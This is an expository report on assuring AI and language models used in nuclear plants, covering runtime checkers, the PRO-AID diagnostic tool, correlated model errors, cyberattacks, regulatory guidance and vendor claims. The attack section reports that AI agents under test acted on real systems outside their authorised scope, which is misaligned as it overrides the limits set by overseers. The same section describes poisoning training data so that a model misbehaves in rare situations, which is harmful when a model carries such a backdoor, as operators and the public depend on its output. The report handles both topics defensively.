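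The checker can also fail because its inputs are incomplete or wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that it can detect an unsafe condition only if the relevant information reaches it, and that a switching threshold derived from tests is not a formal guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that uses the same corrupted camera images or map as the planner can fail along with it, which is a common-cause failure. In the feedwater case, a checker that read the same stuck level gauge as the model would keep approving the model's commands while the steam generator boiled dry.

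The fallback matters as much as the checker. *Towards Safe World Models* stresses that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. A reactor can usually fall back on a trip, but a Simplex design for a power grid would need a backup controller that could keep supply and demand balanced.

### Errors inside the limits

A command can be a mistake even if it satisfies every limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety filters for vehicles focus on immediate matters such as avoiding collisions, so they may allow a turn that is safe in itself but makes the destination unreachable with the remaining fuel or time.

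Reactors have a similar problem with xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. If a model reduces power sharply in the evening, xenon builds up for several hours. Late in a fuel cycle, the reactor may then be unable to return to full power when the grid needs it in the morning. The reduction would not have crossed any safety limit, so a checker could forbid it only if the designers had thought of this consequence and included it in the rules.

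Other mistakes slowly weaken the protection itself. Suppose a standby pump develops hidden faults at a constant rate $\lambda$, and staff find them only by testing it at intervals of $T$. The average chance that it does not start when needed is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a standby pump develops a fault once every ten years on average and is tested every month, the chance that it will fail to start when needed is about 0.4 per cent. If the plant follows an AI assistant's recommendation to test every three months instead, the chance rises to about 1.25 per cent. For two such pumps that fail independently, the chance that neither starts becomes nine times as high. The change has no immediate visible effect, and with fewer tests, staff take longer to notice a problem.

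This advice would affect the plant through a planner who changed a schedule. A document assistant's output reaches a pump only through people, who are subject to automation bias, with no decision module in between. Bounding designs therefore work best for control and worst for advice. Plants now use generative models for advice, and no commercial reactor uses them for control. A plant can still put firm limits on some advice. For example, its scheduling software could reject any test interval longer than the licence allows, whoever proposed it, but advice about an unfamiliar noise in a pump contains no such number to check.

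### PRO-AID and physics-based limits

PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne, shows how far designers can limit a model that explains faults. It finds the faults with physical equations, and a language model only has to explain the result. Each equation relates readings that should agree if the equipment and sensors are healthy. In a heat exchanger with little heat loss, for example, the hot stream should lose as much heat as the cold stream gains. The difference between the two is called the residual:

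$$r=\dot m_h c_h(T_{h,\text{in}}-T_{h,\text{out}})-\dot m_c c_c(T_{c,\text{out}}-T_{c,\text{in}})$$

Here $\dot m$ is the mass flow, $c$ the heat capacity and $T$ the temperature of the hot ($h$) or cold ($c$) stream. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10°C too high, $r$ moves away from zero even though the exchanger is working normally. One residual cannot show which sensor is wrong, but the pattern across several residuals may fit only one fault.

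In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tested the combination on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne. Staff added 10°C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals had moved far enough from zero to count as symptoms, and PRO-AID's logic traced the pattern to that sensor. GPT-4 named the right sensor and explained why the pattern ruled out other faults.

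A program called a "symbolic engine" sits between the two and organises the information GPT-4 receives, such as which sensors each equation uses. Enlit quoted a press release as saying that this engine constrains the model's output, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". The paper supports a weaker claim, because it describes how the engine manages GPT-4's input but describes no separate check of its output. In the published answer, the list of excluded faults skips from F4 to F7. F6 was the actual fault, but Dave and colleagues do not say whether there was an F5 that the model left out.

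One of the functions also goes beyond explaining PRO-AID's diagnosis. When a user asks about a single sensor, the engine calculates statistics and GPT-4 interprets them. GPT-4 flagged a possible fault in the altered sensor because the average and spread of its readings had suddenly risen. For a healthy sensor, it reported a steadily rising average and a growing spread, and concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were correct, but GPT-4 drew them from the statistics alone, without checking them against a physical equation.

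Enlit also reported the engineers' claim that the test showed the system could be trusted in complex systems. But one correct diagnosis in one test is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Argonne National Laboratory has since described wider use of PRO-AID, including studies with nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator and monitoring with data from two US utilities, but it gives no error rate for the explanations.

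Two newer features mean that the physics-based layer needs checking too. A generative model now converts an image of the plant's piping diagram into PRO-AID's input file. If it connected a sensor to the wrong pipe, the equations would describe a different plant, and the explanation could accurately report a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can catch this error by comparing the file with the diagram once, before use. PRO-AID also recalibrates itself during operation. Unless the designers limit how far its settings can move, it might adjust to a heat exchanger that is slowly clogging and treat the fault as normal.

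Even so, it is sound to have PRO-AID make the diagnosis and the language model explain it. An operator who doubts the explanation can check the residuals, and a short conventional program could withhold any answer that named a sensor or fault not in PRO-AID's diagnosis. The same program could print the diagnosis directly, so the operator would still have it if the language model failed.

### Voting among several models

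Some designers would rather have several models answer and take the majority view. If three models are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together in about

$$3\times0.01^2=0.0003$$

or 3 in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors are shared by all three. The shared errors alone occur in 10 cases in 10,000, and coincidences among the rest add about 2 more, so the total is about 12 in 10,000. If half the errors are shared, it is about 51, only half the error rate of a single model. As with identical protection channels, adding more voters would not remove the shared errors.

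*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case that better models will make voting among them safer.

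These percentages cannot go directly into the voting formula, because they measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people too. But agreement on a wrong answer is the dangerous case for a vote, because that answer can win a majority. If three models give three different answers, there is no majority, and the plant can refer the decision to an engineer.

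*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to the shared errors, though the weaker models among the 15 probably lowered it as well. No comparable measurement seems to exist for questions about reactors.

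Shared errors also weaken any plan to have one model check another, such as the Energy Department's plan for a second AI agent to review licensing drafts. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it would have made the same ones.

Combining different methods is a better use of redundancy than adding copies of the same one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives as one reason for the Simplex approach that extra copies remain vulnerable to the correlated faults and design faults common in learned components. A heat-balance equation and a language model could both be wrong about a pump, but seldom for the same reason unless they relied on the same faulty reading.

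### Attacks and network separation

All of these calculations treat errors as chance events, but an attacker can choose when and how a system fails. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million is fairly safe against accidental errors, but not against somebody who knows the question and can put it to the model.

Attackers can manipulate a model's inputs by altering sensor readings or the documents it searches. They can poison its training data, so that it behaves normally in most situations and wrongly in a few. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers would have to happen to try one of those situations. Attackers can also compromise a supplier and tamper with the model, or the software that runs it, before it reaches the plant.

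A checker offers some protection because it works the same way whether a bad command results from error or malice. But it needs true measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves for mobile networks that once an attacker controls enough measurements, no checker that relies on them can reliably tell a safe state from an unsafe one. Sensors that the attacker cannot influence restore the guarantee if they can show by themselves whether the system is safe. This is another reason to give the checker and the protection system their own sensors.

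A plant can also send data out through a one-way link. In a common version, called a data diode, the plant's side has a light transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no signal can travel back. A model outside the plant can then analyse live measurements, but an attacker who takes over the model cannot use the link to send commands. CISA and its partners favour such designs, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the control network.

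The link prevents the model from controlling the plant remotely, but an engineer who reads the model's advice can still act on it. The link also doesn't keep the exported data secret. CISA and its partners warn that a central store of operating data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack, and that a model trained on passing measurements may retain traces of them.

Keeping the model on the plant's own computers deals with the problem of secrecy, and with some of the others.

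| Risk | Model on a vendor's server | Model on the plant's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data leaves the site | Yes | Not through normal use |
| The model changes without notice | Possible | Avoidable, if the plant controls updates |
| Someone alters documents or readings | Possible | Possible |
| The training data was poisoned | Possible | Possible |
| A supplier's files contain tampering | Possible | Possible |

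Training a model from scratch on known text would largely remove the risk of poisoned data, but it can severely limit the model's abilities. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained this way at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, using one graphics processor and one open textbook on Canadian reactors. The model picked up some nuclear vocabulary, but its sentences were sometimes incoherent, and it could process only 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) at a time. A plant that wants a useful assistant will more likely install an open-weight model, which keeps plant data on site but was trained on data that nobody at the plant has seen.

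Suppliers can also bring AI into a plant without the owner intending it. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to ask vendors where the models run, whether they work offline, and how to switch the AI features off. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a model file has not changed since the vendor sent it, but not whether the file was already compromised.

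The risk grows if the model can use tools. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on real systems outside their authorised scope. This is a good reason to enforce an agent's limits with network separation and access controls instead of written instructions. For example, an agent that drafts work orders could have an account that can save drafts but not release them, and no network route to the control system.

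## What regulators and standards bodies have said about AI

Most official guidance on AI in critical infrastructure recommends separate networks, limited access and protection that does not depend on the model. Regulators have published a good deal of guidance since 2024, but hardly any of it is binding. Most of it also treats AI as one technology, so licensees have to work out how it applies to language models.

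| Document | Legal force | Treatment of generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian, British and US principles paper (2024) | None | Passing mentions |
| IAEA report on deploying AI (2025) | Expert advice, without the consensus of member states | Short section on LLMs |
| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency exercise (2026) | None | None; the case was anomaly detection |
| Adelard's report for ONR (2026) | Consultants' advice | Discussed separately |
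| CISA and partner agencies' guidance (2025) | Voluntary | Discussed separately |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in functional safety (2024) | Information only | Not separate |
| EU AI Act | Law, but postponed for infrastructure | Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| European aviation agency's concept paper (2024) | Guidance | Not separate |

### Grading uses by consequence and autonomy

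The principles paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC is the closest nuclear regulators have come to a joint position on AI. Even if one of the three accepts an AI system, the others may make their own assessments and reject a similar one.

The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions by how much a failure could affect safety or security and how autonomously the AI acts. In region 1, a failure would have little effect and people make the decisions, so the licensee has the most flexibility. In region 2, a failure would still have little effect but the AI acts more independently, so the licensee has to keep its performance from degrading. In region 3, an error could seriously affect safety but people can check the output before acting on it, and the regulators want a robust check of every such output. In region 4, people cannot check the output within a reasonable time, so either the AI has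 to work properly or something more robust has to limit the harm.

The region depends on the use, so one language model can fall into several regions. A model that summarises industry news is in region 1. If the same model drafts a test procedure for an auxiliary feedwater pump, it is in region 3, because an unnoticed error could leave the pump unable to start. An assistant that advised operators during a fast accident would probably be in region 4, even if a person made every decision. Under this scheme, the person in charge also needs enough time to check the tool's output, although suppliers often present a tool as low-risk because a person stays in charge.

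The boundaries between regions are not numerical, and placing a use correctly requires knowing how it could affect the plant. Indirect effects could easily be missed, such as the extra reactor trips caused by the turbine maintenance adviser's advice in the regulators' example.

The regulators suggest a gap analysis for AI uses that have no standard of their own, such as an adviser in the control room. The licensee collects the standards that apply to control rooms, software and safety classification, and identifies the clauses that the AI cannot meet. It then finds another way to manage the risk that each unmet clause was meant to control. For example, if a model cannot meet a clause on tracing outputs to requirements, a conventional program that blocks any advice outside the approved procedures might compensate. Existing standards would apply to that program in full.

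The regulators also state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Taken literally, this is too strong, since enough simulated demands could put a limit on the failure probability of a small, fixed network. The statement seems fair for a language model that accepts any question, because nobody can show that the tests resemble real use. The regulators conclude that confidence may have to come from the systems around the AI.

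The IAEA likewise recommends more scrutiny for riskier uses, though it leaves the safety and security of AI to a separate publication. It notes that if a model becomes important to safety, the plant may have to reclassify the equipment that feeds it. For example, a vibration sensor with no safety class may need one, even though the sensor itself has not changed. The agency also advises plants to contact their regulator even about uses that do not affect the licence, since an inspector could still object if a tool led staff away from established procedures.

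The chapter's advice on reactor control is inconsistent. It recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control", but it also suggests strict limits for an AI that controls a reactor and a backup for an AI that performs emergency shutdown. The chapter probably collects general precautions from several contributors. A licensee could not use it as strong support for either position.

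According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), a project of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, brought regulators, licensees and technologists together for two workshops. They examined a mock safety, security, safeguards and environmental case for an AI application that detects anomalies in live operating data.

Participants considered what would happen if a plant used such a tool to justify running closer to its operating limits. The monitoring aid would then become part of the safety argument, because the plant would be relying on the model's warnings in place of some of its margin. Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They also concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences.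 They are surely right, because even a faithful explanation of one answer does not show how often the model is wrong.

Another concern was that if regulators could watch live plant data, people might begin to expect them to notice problems, which could blur the licensee's legal responsibility. The participants recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance on uncertainty, validation and safe operating ranges for AI, which suggests that little such guidance exists.

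### Advice specific to language models

The plainest official statement about LLMs comes from outside the nuclear field. CISA and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and hallucinations could give operators false information.

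"Safety" in their guidance means functional safety, which concerns physical systems that can hurt people or damage property. The warning therefore covers a model that decides whether to close a dam's gates, but not one that summarises the operator's emails. It is less clear whether the warning covers a model that advises the operator to close the gates, if the operator nearly always agrees. The second reason is about misleading people, so the agencies' concern evidently extends to advice, but they do not say how much human checking would be enough.

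The agencies place LLMs on the business network, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. This describes typical use and does not prohibit LLMs closer to the equipment, though the agencies' preference for one-way data links also suggests keeping LLMs on the business network. If an AI updates control logic, the agencies want a person to be required to intervene at certain points, and the plant to return to a system without AI if performance falls below set thresholds.

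They do not supply those thresholds. Their worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system should cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and use no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. False alarms should be "rare". The example calls for reliable detection but sets no target for missed failures. The stakes are low because the main risk is replacing equipment too early. Still, an owner who copied this format would set precise targets for savings without a figure for how often the model may be wrong.

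In its report for ONR, Adelard considers it generally impossible to eliminate hallucination in LLMs, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct it. Adelard also warns that fluent text makes people credit a model with understanding it lacks, and that they may then use it for tasks nobody has assured it for. Staff who find that an assistant quotes procedures accurately might start asking it whether a noisy pump is safe to run. The evidence for the original use would not cover the new one.

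Adelard recommends assessing what it calls the AI-modulated system, which includes the people, data, training, monitoring software and suppliers as well as the model. This approach suits a document assistant particularly well, because the assistant's errors reach the plant only through people. Adelard also cautions against using a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for AI errors that are hard to identify. If a system kept learning in service, its licensee would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases and largely confines its analysis to models trained before deployment.

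In Britain, ONR and the Environment Agency tried out mock safety, security and environmental cases for two AI applications in a regulatory "sandbox" and published the results in 2023. According to the IAEA's summary, the exercise led to recommendations to introduce AI in phases and compare its benefits with those of existing technology. Adelard now recommends research to turn general principles into specific claims and establish what evidence vendors could provide for each. That would be a sensible route to acceptance criteria, but ONR would still have to decide which evidence was good enough.

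### Where the NRC stands in late 2026

The NRC began by reviewing whether its existing regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It started the review in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. It found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas where clarification or further guidance might help. The gaps include guides written on the assumption that a person performs an action, and guidance on periodic testing, software for critical applications and training.

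"Generally sufficient" means that the NRC could apply most of its rules to an AI system, not that such a system could comply with them. The requirement for independent design checks, for instance, applies without amendment to a language model in a protection system, as it does to any other safety-related equipment. But the applicant would have no accepted way to check billions of weights. Gaps in the rules are also easier to close than gaps in the evidence. The NRC could fairly quickly rewrite a guide that assumes a human operator, while a method for demonstrating a model's reliability would need research.

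The agency's plans have meanwhile shifted toward its own use of AI. The first of five goals in its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 was to be ready to make decisions about AI in the industry. Flanders's later *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets goals for staff productivity, training and infrastructure, and contains no criteria for licensees. The comparison is a little unfair, because Flanders wrote the second plan under a presidential order on federal AI policy and did not present it as guidance for industry.

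That plan is already out of date. Caroline Carusone replaced Flanders as chief AI officer in June 2026, and at an NRC workshop in September she described a change of approach. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that a "reformulated" strategy for 2027 and beyond was months away. Carusone said that when licensees use AI, the NRC needs to understand what the AI does, the evidence involved and how it could fail, and that the NRC was evaluating where its regulatory approaches might need to change. These are the right things to examine, but an applicant cannot yet tell what answers would satisfy the NRC.

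NRC staff already use generative AI, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and an internal chatbot called SimplifAI. SimplifAI has run on an OpenAI model since August 2025 and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the chatbot's developers built in standing instructions about the agency's mission and principles of good regulation, so employees do not have to write them into each question. The NRC's public inventory of AI uses has four entries, compared with nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that the agency had grouped many uses together and that most were still pilots.

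Flanders lists more ambitious uses as under way or in development, including help with reviewing power uprate and licence renewal applications. Help with these reviews deserves more attention than summarising meetings. In Idaho National Laboratory's tests, a model drafting part of an uprate application reported results that nobody had calculated. A reviewing model might accept such results where a human reviewer might ask to see the calculation. Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, so if the applicant and the regulator both relied on them, the review could lose some of the independence that makes it worthwhile.

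The NRC can limit this risk by keeping technical judgement with its staff. Carusone told the workshop that employees must learn how to check and challenge AI output and when human judgement has to prevail. The agency does not appear to have published error rates for SimplifAI or how often reviewers catch its mistakes.

By late 2026, the NRC's page on preparing for AI used "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in most places, though the old term remains in the names of some documents and projects. Outside the agency, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people. The NRC applies the term to much more modest work, such as a project with French and German organisations on using language processing to classify reports of plant events.

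Only the name seems to have changed, because the page still describes the same 2024 documents and their conclusions. But a licensee who searched the site for "artificial intelligence" might miss relevant material, and a reader could mistake "SI" for a new category with its own rules. According to FedScoop, Sall expects to put new content on the AI pages in 2027.

### Standards and laws in other fields

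International standards bodies have come closest to classifying AI by whether engineers know how to assure it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, gives each application a usage level and a technology class. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D, it cannot affect one. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, while for class III engineers know of no sufficient set of methods.

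A language model in a protection system would be at level A and, on present evidence, in class III. The same model would be at level B if it wrote conventional trip code, and the turbine maintenance adviser would be at level C. A small network with a proof about its output might be in class II. Because the classes depend on available verification methods, an unchanged technology can move from class III to class II when someone finds a better way to verify it.

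A technical report sets no requirements. ISO and the IEC planned a successor that would set them, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it was still a draft in 2025. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI and does not establish that a particular model is safe.

The IEC's nuclear subcommittee has published a technical report on AI applications, but there appears to be no AI counterpart to IEC 60880, its standard for the most important safety software. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) thought that AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely in the near future and advised starting from existing standards. CISA and its partners found a similar shortage of AI standards for industrial control systems, since current ones mostly suit office systems.

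The EU AI Act is binding, but its requirements for AI in infrastructure do not apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. Nuclear plants supply electricity, so a safety component in one could count as high-risk, though national nuclear regulators would still decide whether the plant was safe. A tool that only searches documents probably would not count.

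The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes helping the people who oversee a system stay aware of automation bias. But it requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and suppliers of infrastructure components may assess their own compliance without an outside body. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, but meeting them would not qualify a model as a safety component.

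Aviation has a more detailed process. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, and freezes the model before approval. The applicant also provides a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its training data. Such a limit could be useful evidence for a small network with a few measured inputs, but the provable limits for very large networks are usually too loose to support a strong claim.

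The paper covers supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they do not. It leaves reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, for later. Most LLM developers use rewards in training, so current chatbots fall at least partly outside its scope. EASA began consulting on formal provisions for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the power grid, none of which appears to set requirements specific to AI. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory and treats AI mainly as support for human operators. The ordinary standards still apply when operators use AI, so a grid company has no special excuse if an operator disconnects the wrong line on a model's advice.

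### Missing acceptance criteria

None of these bodies states the criteria a generative model would have to meet to perform a safety function. ONR does set a numerical target for any computer-based safety system, with or without AI: the best reliability that can normally be claimed is one failure in 10,000 demands. But there is no agreed method for showing that a language model meets such a target. The method would have to specify which tests count, how to judge prose answers, and what evidence can replace the inspection of code.

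Regulators have some reason not to set acceptance criteria yet. No licensee is known to have proposed a generative model for a safety function, and criteria written without a real case could be wrong or soon out of date. Setting a pass mark too early might also encourage developers to train models for the test. But without criteria, the first applicant would have to develop the method and the evidence together, not knowing whether the regulator would accept either.

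Criteria for narrower uses would be easier to write and more useful now. For example, before a plant uses its document assistant's answers in work plans for safety equipment, a regulator could require the plant to measure how often the assistant cites a superseded procedure and how often staff notice. Plants could collect those figures with tools they already have.

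## Why deployment plans run ahead of the evidence

No plant appears to have published figures of that kind, yet most American reactors have already taken up some form of AI. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, a review by the consultancy ScottMadden of more than 60 AI deployments at over ten US operators, reports that roughly 60 per cent are in active use without any quantified benefit. The count includes predictive tools as well as language models. ScottMadden sells help with such projects, so it gains from finding that plants need it. Still, the figure suggests that plants are adopting AI mostly for reasons other than measured results.

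### Electricity demand and the 18-month limit

Data centres need so much electricity that AI companies have become eager customers of the nuclear industry. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, they want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so reactors not yet started cannot meet that date. Existing plants can help a little. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, aims to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in 2028, according to NBC Los Angeles (*Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). The White House also wants 5 gigawatts from power uprates. Language models might speed up the regulatory applications, though not the construction.

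Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, added deadlines. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within 12. The NRC also had a separate 18-month deadline to rewrite its regulations. The order aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, which would mean adding an average of 11.5 gigawatts a year, or about one large reactor a month.

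The 18-month licensing limit has directly encouraged the use of generative AI. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* presents the Energy Department's work on AI tools as a response to the limit. But the limit applies to the NRC's decision, and an applicant writes most of the application before the NRC starts its review. The department's 208-page demonstration therefore sped up work that the deadline does not cover. If a hasty draft contains more errors, NRC staff have to find them within the 18 months.

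The deadline puts more direct pressure on the NRC to use AI in its own reviews, especially because it is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

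### Retiring staff and operating costs

Plants are also short of experienced people. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says that one in four nuclear workers is retiring. VCAOnline's *Company's technology is already deployed in 60+ nuclear reactors across North America* quotes one of the firm's principals as saying that this will happen "in the coming years". How unusual this is depends heavily on the number of years. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, a quarter of any workforce retires every ten years, so losing a quarter in five years would be twice the normal rate. SJF Ventures adds that far fewer new graduates are looking for jobs at operating plants, which would be a problem at either rate.

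A shortage of experienced engineers makes an AI assistant more attractive, but it also makes the assistant's mistakes harder to catch. An engineer who would notice that 55 psig is the wrong design pressure may have just retired.

Plants also want to cut costs. In an interview, *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn's founders say early designers expected plants to have 300 or 400 staff, but many sites now employ 700 to 800 or more per reactor. They blame documentation, compliance and procedure writing. Part of that work is probably wasteful, but the early expectations date from the 1950s and 1960s, before Three Mile Island led regulators to demand more training and better procedures. The staffing figures also combine people who do clerical work, such as renumbering forms, with people who check each other's calculations.

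Idaho National Laboratory, which has less commercial interest in the technology, also considers the work expensive. Its *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* says that labour-intensive maintenance has driven up operating costs. *ION Business Operation Model Analysis* (2024) found that five changes, including automated planning and troubleshooting, would very probably save more than they cost. Some utilities verified details of the inputs, but the savings were estimated with a probabilistic model, not measured at plants that had made the changes.

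### Commercial ties and national rivalry

Some AI firms sell tools to the nuclear industry and also need its power. Microsoft's software drafts licensing documents in the Energy Department's trials, and the company has agreed to buy electricity from Constellation. Nvidia has invested an undisclosed amount in Atomic Canyon, Axios reports, and the data centres that use Nvidia's chips need electricity. Some large cloud companies are willing to cover cost overruns on new reactors, according to SJF Ventures' *With a Workforce Crisis on the Horizon, the Nuclear Industry is Betting*.

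Officials describe this arrangement as an advantage. The American Nuclear Society's *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* reports Idaho National Laboratory's hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which AI speeds up nuclear deployment and reactors power more AI. But the arrangement also lets a company gain twice from an earlier licence, by selling the software and by getting the power. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI companies' investments in nuclear suppliers could weaken safety culture. However, these companies would also lose heavily from an accident, and there seems to be no public case of a plant dropping a safety check at an AI company's request. The conflict of interest is a good reason for independent measurements, but it does not show that the tools are unsafe.

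National rivalry makes any delay look worse. Another order signed on the same day as Executive Order 14300 cites "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", and a third directs the Energy Department to treat AI data centres on its sites as critical defence facilities. At the December 2025 symposium, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the relationship between nuclear power and AI a "structural alliance", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that the race is real. Either way, rivalry probably affects federal deadlines much more than it affects a plant manager's choice of search software.

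### The 38,000 condition reports

The best-known figure for time saved appears to come from SJF Ventures, which invested in Nuclearn as part of a $10.5 million funding round. SJF says that "in one case" Nuclearn's software automated 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports, saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time. It does not name the plant or plants, say what period the figures cover, or explain who measured the hours and how.

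The figures imply about 33,000 automated reports and a saving of ten minutes on each. Someone may have timed the work before and after automation, or multiplied the number of reports by an assumed ten minutes. Nuclearn uses the second method in *Backlogs are risk*, on its website. It assumes about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of screening for each, and automation of half of them, which saves five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year. The calculation doesn't subtract the time spent checking the software's choices or correcting its mistakes.

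Even at face value, the saving is modest. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* gives a plant's output as 10,000 to 20,000 such reports a year, so 38,000 would be two to four years' worth at one plant. The 5,600 hours saved over that time would be the work of roughly one full-time employee, at a site that may employ 700 people.

The 87 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how difficult the sorting was. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that some reports concern problems as minor as broken office chairs. A plant whose staff report every broken chair can automate the sorting of a larger share of its reports than one whose staff report only equipment faults.

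SJF Ventures claims "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support" for Nuclearn's software, but doesn't define accuracy. If one report in 2,000 described a failure that matters for safety, a program that labelled every report harmless would be 99.95% accurate, yet it would miss all 19 such failures in 38,000 reports. Nuclearn's software presumably does much better, but a plant can't tell that from this figure. It would need to know what share of the reports describing serious failures the software recognised.

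Engineers could learn more by rereading 3,000 of the automated reports, chosen at random. This would take about 500 hours, or 9 per cent of the time supposedly saved. If they found no missed failures, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one automated report in 1,000 contained one. Up to 33 of the 33,000 reports could still contain a missed failure, so the engineers would also need to test the software on reports of known failures.

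### NuScale's search times

NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, announced on 25 August 2026 that it would give its engineers AI tools based on Nuclearn's AtomAssist. Benzinga's *NuScale Power Deploys Nuclear-Specific AI Tools To Support Its Engineering And Knowledge-Management* (2026) reports that NuScale's own proof of concept showed such tools could reduce the time needed to find relevant information "by as much as 80%".

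The announcement does not give the number of searches NuScale timed, the engineers' previous search method, or the tool's error rate. "As much as" describes the best result, so the claim would be true if one search in ten took 80 per cent less time and the other nine took as long as before. If all ten searches had originally taken the same time, the average saving would be 8 per cent.

Press coverage soon dropped the qualifications. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) wrote that the trial had "successfully demonstrated" the reduction. A day after the announcement, Benzinga (2026) reported a premarket rise in NuScale's share price, with the subheading "Proof of Concept Shows 80% Time Reduction". NuScale has an interest in appearing fast, since its commercial partner was still negotiating in August to sell power from NuScale's reactors to the Tennessee Valley Authority, as NuScale Power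 (2026) told investors.

The tool may well find documents faster, but finding them is only part of an engineer's work. Suppose an engineer spends 15 minutes of an hour-long task searching. Cutting the search time by 80 per cent saves 12 minutes, or a fifth of the hour. If the engineer then spends 12 minutes checking whether the tool missed a relevant document, the task still takes an hour.

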